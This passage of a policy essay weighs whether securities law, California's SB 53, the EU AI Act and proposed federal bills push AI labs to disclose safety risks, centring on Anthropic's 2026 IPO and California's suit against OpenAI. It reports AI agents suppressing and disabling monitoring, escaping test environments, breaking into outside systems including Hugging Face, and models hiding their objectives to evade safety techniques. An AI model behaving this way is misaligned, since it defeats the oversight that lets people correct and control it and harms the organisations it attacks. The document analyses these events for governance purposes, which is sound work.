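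Coxon's criticism is more believable because resigning cost him money. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could benefit from damage to a rival, but he criticized OpenAI just as strongly. His departure is mild evidence against the idea that openness keeps researchers from leaving. Anthropic had let outsiders see more of its work than its rivals had, and Coxon left anyway because he objected to the race itself.

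California's SB 53 would have done little to protect him. It protects staff responsible for safety only when they report to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover a post on X or a conversation with METR. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

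Employees also worry about dangers that fall outside the law's definition of catastrophe. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California court, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). If his account is right, he might still win under the state's general employment law, but a warning about bias would not qualify under SB 53. He now heads an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

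Listing on a stock exchange also gives staff protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Any employee of a listed American company, whether they work in engineering, sales or safety, can report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or the government, and the company may not punish them for it. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A dangerous model is not fraud in itself, so the Act would protect an employee who reported one only if they reasonably believed the company had misled investors about it.

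### What a prospectus must reveal

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the previous record as the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, raised in June.

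A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Its main part is the prospectus for investors. The company must describe its business, publish audited accounts, say who controls it and what it pays its leaders, report important lawsuits and explain the main risks of buying its shares. The SEC's staff read the document and ask questions, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that claiming otherwise is a crime.

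The Securities Act of 1933 imposes unusually heavy liability for false statements in this document, and deliberate lies can lead to prison. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false statement of an important fact or the omission of a required one without proving intent, as can investors in the foreign companies that sold new shares in New York. The directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated properly. Goldman Sachs, listed first among the banks on Anthropic's cover page, therefore had its own reason to check what Anthropic said.

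Investors can recover the difference between the offering price and what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic's offering price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price would have to fall by about a quarter from there before anyone who bought in the offering could claim a loss under this rule. If a false statement then pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, those buyers could claim about $8.1 billion. That is about 8,100 times California's maximum penalty for one violation, and the EU's cap on fines would reach that amount only for a company with $270 billion in yearly turnover.

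Fewer people may be able to sue than these figures suggest. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that investors suing under this rule must show that their shares came from the registered offering. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so people who bought on the open market may be unable to prove whose shares they got. Investors can also use the rule for at most three years after the offering. After that, they have to show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly.

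These rules protect people who buy shares. A fact counts as important if a reasonable investor would want to know it when deciding whether to buy. A risk to other people matters in a prospectus only if it might also hurt the company through lawsuits, lost sales or new laws. A 10% chance of the company losing $1 billion is clearly worth disclosing, but the company could argue that it needn't disclose a much larger harm to others if nobody could make it pay for the damage.

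Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for counting harms as costs to the company in its risk warnings. The warnings fill about 30% of the 240,000-word filing, but they mention people's overreliance on AI only once and never mention the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a business school dean who keeps a register of 103 AI risks and of who has borne the harm, wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the harm to everyone else.

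Anthropic already has a small duty of this kind. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, and Delaware law makes it report periodically on how it has served both. Chakravorti finds that its disclosures describe effort more than results. Outsiders cannot enforce the duty, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it.

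### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model that pursued the wrong goals could undermine that work or the training of later models. It said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". Nolan also points to a warning that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

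The warning about measurement is a useful admission, and it is consistent with METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's risk reports had already covered such problems, though, in more depth and with evidence. The prospectus adds legal liability but gives investors little new information about safety.

Other readers thought Anthropic had played down the dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned extinction only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and made itself look less willing to pay for safety than it is. He also pointed out a tension in its business plan, since Anthropic said it would lose to rivals unless it could use AI to improve its own AI, a development Amodei had said labs should slow down.

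The shares opened 34% above their offering price despite the warnings. Investors may have thought that catastrophe was unlikely, or that most of the harm would fall on others.

### Whether investors paid for openness

The record sale does not show that investors reward disclosure. SpaceX held the previous record, although its AI lab, xAI, had tied for last in the 2025 transparency index. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also sells rockets and satellites, but having a secretive AI lab did not stop it from raising money. Anthropic's growth alone could explain its price. The finance studies had the same problem, because companies tended to list in New York after doing well.

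Anthropic's shares were also not yet publicly traded when it published its risk report in August and let in METR's team in October, so nobody can measure how the market reacted. Now that they are, researchers can look at how the price moves on days when METR publishes a review or the company reports an incident. If investors valued a disclosure at 2% of the company, it would be worth about $30 billion at the offering price. But a newly listed share can easily move by 2% in a day for no obvious reason, so it would take many such events to detect an effect of that size.

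### The founders keep control

Shareholders who dislike what Anthropic discloses can sell, but they cannot vote its leaders out. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board through another class of share. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't have to follow some of the exchange's standards on independent directors.

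In the cross-listing studies, companies whose owners had many votes but a small share of the profits tended not to list in New York. Anthropic's founders have arranged an extreme gap between their votes and their share of the profits, and investors bought the shares anyway. But the worry about the owners in those studies was that they would take money for themselves, whereas Anthropic's founders could use their votes to spend money on safety when shareholders would prefer to keep it.

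This weakens the comparison between listing and accepting strict safety rules. Securities law binds managers to shareholders, who may want less testing and faster releases. The founders' votes protect the company's safety promises from that pressure, but only as long as the founders want to keep those promises.

### Labs inside larger groups

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for years, and xAI became part of a listed company in June. All three must report important facts to investors, but what counts as important depends on the size of the whole group. If a lab makes up a tenth of its group's value and an incident cuts the lab's value by 5%, the group loses 0.5%, which its lawyers might reasonably call unimportant. The same incident at Anthropic would cut the whole company's value by 5%. A lab that is most of its company is therefore under more pressure to disclose its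 problems, and its investors can react to them more clearly.

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Until it does, it doesn't have to publish a prospectus or regular reports for investors. It can't legally lie to the people who buy its shares privately, but it can tell them things the public never sees. Its recent incidents and dismissals have raised more questions than any other lab's, and a prospectus would have to describe any of these events that matter to its finances.

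### Whether listing binds a lab more than an AI law

No AI law carries penalties nearly as heavy as those in the securities law that now covers Anthropic. Leaving that system is also hard, because a listed company can usually stop reporting to the SEC only after reducing its registered shareholders to a few hundred. The studies that found weak enforcement looked at foreign companies, which get exemptions that American companies don't. Shareholders also sue American companies often.

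| | US securities law, for a listed lab | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the disclosures | Facts that matter to investors | Risks, tests, incidents | Catastrophic risks, incidents |
| Duty to assess the model's risks | No | Yes | Yes, by the lab's own method |
| Who can act | Shareholders, SEC, prosecutors | Commission | Attorney General |
| Cost of a false statement | Investors' losses, possibly billions; prison for deliberate fraud | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Up to $1m per violation |

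Sceptics reply that telling investors a model might escape its controls does not commit Anthropic to preventing it. The warning mainly protects the company, because an investor who read it will struggle to claim that the company misled them. On this view, the 69,800 words of warnings are more like insurance than a commitment, and the company has an incentive to mention every danger without describing any of them well.

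The sceptics are mostly right, but courts and the SEC do not let companies describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. Facebook, now Meta, paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for telling investors that others might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to shareholders who accused it of hiding a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. Each sum is at least a hundred times the most California could fine a lab for one violation. A lab that warned investors its models might escape while concealing that one already had would be taking the same risk. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models, so investors could hardly claim it had hidden those.

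Securities law still leaves large gaps. Anthropic has to be truthful about what it knows, but the law does not require it to find out whether a model is dangerous, so it can still defend itself by saying it has not tested for that. Courts also tend to treat general statements, such as a commitment to safety, as too vague to mislead anyone. A broken promise counts as a lie only if the company never meant to keep it or had already broken it when it made the promise.

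Shareholders have the strongest legal claims when a company misstates specific facts about the present or past, and a lab could use this to make worldwide adoption more credible. It could state in its annual report that in the past year it prepared a Model Report to the EU's standard for every model it released anywhere, and that an outside evaluator read them all. If that were false, American shareholders could sue, even over a model released only in Asia that the Commission has no power to ask about. But they would win only if a reasonable investor would have cared, so the statement would have little legal force unless investors had already begun to value disclosure.

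## What weakens the incentive for AI labs

A careful lab gains from adopting strict disclosure rules when the reward for being believed, V, exceeds the cost of compliance, k, plus its expected penalties, p₁F. Adoption helps outsiders tell careful labs from careless ones only if a careless lab's expected penalties, p₂F, are high enough to deter it from adopting the rules too. Five conditions in late 2026 weaken the incentive to adopt. Regulators may punish labs for what they disclose, the law is starting to require what labs could have volunteered, Congress may override the strictest state rules, no lab has yet paid a fine under those rules, and labs can take back most of their promises. Some of these pressures resemble those that reduced the value of a New York listing after Sarbanes-Oxley.

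### The price of candor

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to treat the company more strictly than less transparent competitors. If that is right, openness raises p₁, because regulators learn about a careful lab's small failures but may never hear about a secretive lab's larger ones.

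In the earlier example, the careful lab's yearly chance of a penalty would have to rise from 5% to 40% before adoption stopped being profitable. If worldwide adoption costs 2 and earns 10, a rise of only four percentage points would cancel the gain.

A prospectus lists every danger the company can think of, so a warning in one is weak evidence on its own. The California suit against OpenAI and the planned European investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence, but only if the regulators would not have learned the facts without the companies' disclosures.

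Suppose that an incident costs a lab 100 once regulators know about it. If the lab stays silent, regulators still find out with probability e, and then add a further penalty C for concealment. Silence pays when

e(100 + C) < 100.

If regulators have a 50% chance of detecting concealment, they must at least double the penalty for it to make disclosure worthwhile. If they have a 90% chance, raising the penalty by 12% is enough.

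California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. Disclosure did not cause this case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Since the victim already knew, e was close to 1 and silence would only have added C.

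Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes how Attorney General Rob Bonta cites two of OpenAI's own publications against it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either fact, and lawyers at other labs will have noticed that publishing them gave Bonta evidence to use against OpenAI.

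Much of the complaint is about secrecy, however. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says it misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. If OpenAI had published every incident, he would have had a stronger claim about danger and a weaker one about deception. It is unclear which claim would matter more in court.

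OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California's suit singled the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If every lab does have this problem, those that have said least about it have so far avoided lawsuits. But reporting an escape evidently isn't enough to bring a suit, since Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes in the same weeks and California has sued only OpenAI, whose attack was much larger.

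The European investigations fit Anthropic's warning better. The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organization. Anthropic had found Claude's break-ins by searching its own transcripts, and the organizations attacked might never have traced them to the company. With e that low, Anthropic could probably have avoided an investigation by saying nothing. But Meta also disclosed an escape and is not among the reported targets.

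The consequences for Anthropic are modest so far, since an investigation can end without a fine, but the effect on other labs could be worse. A lab that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. If regulators mainly pursue labs that do search, they discourage searching as well as disclosure, and they reward the excuse that Dye's model predicts, "we have not tested for that". Neither the labs nor the public would then learn what a search would have found.

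### Common rules leave less to volunteer

As the law requires more disclosure, voluntary disclosure becomes weaker evidence that a lab can be trusted, which reduces V. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) points out that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Congress is considering national versions.

In December 2026, a lab that reports every critical incident within 72 hours and publishes a yearly independent audit goes well beyond what any American law requires. From January 2028, the law will require large labs to do both, so a large lab that does them will show only that it complies.

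Common rules can shrink the reward for being the first to adopt the strictest ones by making careless labs rarer. In the earlier example, one lab in four was careless and the first adopter gained 25. If common rules reduced the share of careless labs to one in ten, outsiders would value an unlabeled lab at 90, and the first adopter would gain only 10.

Common disclosure rules lower compliance costs, because a lab can reuse documents it wrote for one regulator. But they also remove the easiest ways to stand out. Once every large lab has a framework, an incident deadline and an auditor, the remaining options are to publish the Model Report that now goes only to the AI Office, report near misses, or let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. These reveal the most to rivals and regulators, so a lab that wants to exceed the common rules has to disclose more for a smaller reward.

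A lab outside the four regimes, such as one that sells only in the Gulf, would still stand out by accepting any of them, but OpenAI or Google would not.

Convergence also helps careful labs, because customers can compare audit summaries when every lab has to publish one in the same form. A lab with a clean audit can then show that it is better than one with a long list of deviations. This rewards the lab for its audit results but not for volunteering, because its rivals had to be audited too.

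This assumes that outsiders expect the common rules to work. If outsiders think careless labs ignore the rules, an unlabeled lab is still worth only 75, and a believable extra commitment is still worth 25.

### Federal bills that would override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The 2026 proposals to override those laws include something in exchange, usually a national disclosure regime.

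In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

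On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would grow with their size and include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors want uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

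Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Lansing highlights a provision that would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. The Next Web reported that the bill would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Senators also had a draft, and in November House members proposed plans that would leave stronger state laws in place.

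| Proposal | Date | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | June 2026 | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Sets uniform national standards in place of a state patchwork |
| Anthropic's bill | October 2026 | Overrides some of them; Anthropic is rewriting the wording |
| House plans | November 2026 | Keep stronger state laws |

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits of advanced AI developers. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then will have to start again.

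Federal law's effect on the adoption condition depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor, as in the November House plans, would extend some disclosure duties nationwide and leave Illinois free to require more. A ceiling would remove the state penalties, which would lower p₂F, so a careless lab would risk less by claiming to follow strict rules. It would also stop California from using SB 53 to enforce the wider promises a lab had written into its framework, so labs would lose a useful way to commit themselves.

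A federal ceiling would not necessarily reduce disclosure overall. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, which California and New York do not, so some labs might have to reveal more than they do today. Overriding state laws would also leave the European duties in place. The EU rules would then be even more clearly the ones to adopt, and American labs that wanted to be believed would depend more on a foreign regulator.

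The possibility that Congress will override state law makes a lab's promise to follow that law a weaker commitment, even if Congress never does so. A lab that promises to follow the strictest rules in force anywhere can lobby for weaker rules and still technically keep its promise. Lansing thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of its own regulation, noting that it opposed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53 a year later. A more generous reading is that Anthropic wants one enforceable national law and is negotiating to get it. Outsiders could tell which reading is right by whether the rewritten bill lets states pass stricter rules. A lab could avoid the problem by naming the rules it will follow, such as the EU Code as it stood in December 2026, and promising to keep following them even if lawmakers weaken them.

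### No fines yet

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months with no public report of a penalty. The Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for four months but had fined none. It told reporters that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

A record of zero penalties is some evidence of weak enforcement, but less than it seems. If eight labs were subject to a law for a year and two of them were careless, the penalty rates from the earlier example (5% for careful labs and 60% for careless ones) would give a 12% chance that no lab was penalized. If those rates were a quarter as high, the chance would be 67%. A year without penalties is therefore more than five times as likely under the weaker enforcement. But investigations often take longer than a year, so strong enforcement could also produce no penalties at first.

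The empty record is worrying mainly because it may reflect gaps in the law. California used unfair-competition and nuisance law against OpenAI because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident apparently did not cover the year's most serious one. Europe may have a similar gap, since the AI Act exempts research and both labs' breaches happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI could also argue that its attack came shortly before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August.

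Regulators do seem willing to act. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and is monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). But general laws apply to every company, whether or not it has accepted strict disclosure rules, so most of their penalties do not help outsiders tell which labs have accepted those rules.

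Bonta's deception claim may be an exception. He argues that OpenAI misled people by describing safeguards it did not maintain. If a court accepts this, a lab that publicly promised worldwide adoption and secretly ignored it could face a similar claim in California, even over models that SB 53 does not cover. The penalty is $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large because courts can count violations generously. In 2022 a California appeals court let stand about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the company had made so many separate misleading communications. A ruling against OpenAI could therefore make voluntary promises far more expensive to break, which would also give cautious lawyers a reason to remove them.

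Regulators also need experts who can judge what labs send them, and the labs can hire from the same small group. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* argues that California has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

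If penalties stay rare, a careless lab has good reason to sign disclosure rules without following them. Signing the EU Code takes some paperwork, and the lab can expect to keep the benefit for as long as nobody checks. Outsiders eventually learn this and trust the signature less. The first large European fine would hurt one signatory but make the other signatures more credible, as long as the Commission fined the lab for breaking the rules and not for reporting a problem that a rival had hidden.

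### Promises that a lab can rewrite

Even under Rule 12h-6, a foreign company needed about a year to get out of American disclosure rules, but a lab can rewrite its safety framework at any time. Except under California's law, it does not have to publish the new version.

Easy exit lowers p₂F, because a careless lab can leave before it gets caught. With the earlier figures, a careless lab would expect to lose 120 in penalties if it had to stay bound for a year after it started cutting corners, but only about 15 if it could leave after a month. Because 15 is much less than the reward of 100, the lab would adopt the rules, benefit from the trust and leave when the rules became inconvenient.

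Some labs' safety frameworks allow them to relax their commitments depending on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These clauses concern safeguards, which cost far more than disclosure, so labs might keep disclosure promises for longer. No lab has yet had to decide whether to keep publishing while a rival that published nothing pulled ahead.

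The defense of the clauses is that if a careful lab kept to its safeguards while a careless one overtook it, the careless lab would set the pace, and the public might be no safer. This is a reasonable argument against slowing down but a weaker one against disclosure, because a lab can tell the public about its risks without delaying a release.

Rivalry raises the cost of some disclosures, which adds to k. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment for this reason. It also warned investors that the rules it campaigns for could slow its growth relative to competitors.

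Labs might all stay silent even though they would all prefer that everyone published. Suppose that two labs could each publish detailed test results. A lab that publishes gains 10 in trust but loses 15 because its rival catches up, and the rival gains 10. If both publish, each ends up 5 better off than if neither does. But each lab does better by staying silent, whether its rival publishes (a gain of 10 instead of 5) or not (0 instead of a loss of 5).

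A rival learns little of competitive value from an incident report that describes how an agent got past a firewall, though the report may help it fix the same flaw. Labs should therefore find it easier to share incidents than capability results, although incidents are the disclosures regulators are most likely to use against them.

A lab could use a contract to make its promises harder to rewrite, as companies on Brazil's Novo Mercado did. It could give an outside evaluator access for three years, with a year's notice before either side could end the agreement and a large payment if the lab broke it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no such binding terms, so adding them would be convincing and would burden a careful lab very little.

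### What would strengthen the incentive

A serious incident can make people distrust every lab, so the first to adopt strict disclosure rules gains more by standing out. The attack on Hugging Face had some of this effect. Within three months, OpenAI had asked California for a stricter law and Anthropic had given METR's evaluators access. But incidents also lead lawmakers to make disclosure compulsory, as Congress did after Enron, so a lab that waits for the next disaster before volunteering may have only a few months before the law requires the same of everyone.

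Labs would have less to lose from disclosure if regulators protected those that report problems in good faith. Halving the penalty of 100 for a lab that came forward first would make reporting worthwhile for any incident with at least an even chance of coming out, even without an extra penalty for concealment. American aviation has worked this way for decades. Pilots can report safety problems to a program run by NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

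California does not reduce penalties for a lab that comes forward. The Commission's allowance for signatories of the EU Code does not specifically reward a lab for reporting an incident before anyone else finds it.

A careless lab could use such protection to excuse its conduct, which would lower p₂F. Regulators could limit this risk by protecting only prompt reports made before the victim or an investigator finds the problem, and by withdrawing protection from a lab that keeps reporting the same failure. Anthropic's three break-ins would probably qualify, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would not, because Hugging Face told OpenAI about it.

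Labs could deal with rivalry by adopting the rules together. In the example of the two labs, each gains 5 if both publish, and an agreement with penalties would stop either from reading the other's results while hiding its own. Competition authorities would probably object less to an agreement to publish than to one to slow down, since publication doesn't restrict what companies sell. Six large companies already belong to the White House accord, and they could add a promise to publish their auditors' findings.

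If all the labs adopt the strictest disclosure rules, none of them stands out. The reward would have to come to the whole group, for example through lighter regulation or higher demand for AI. A lab that hoped to win business from its rivals by being the most open would have less to gain from joining than one that wanted the whole industry to be trusted.
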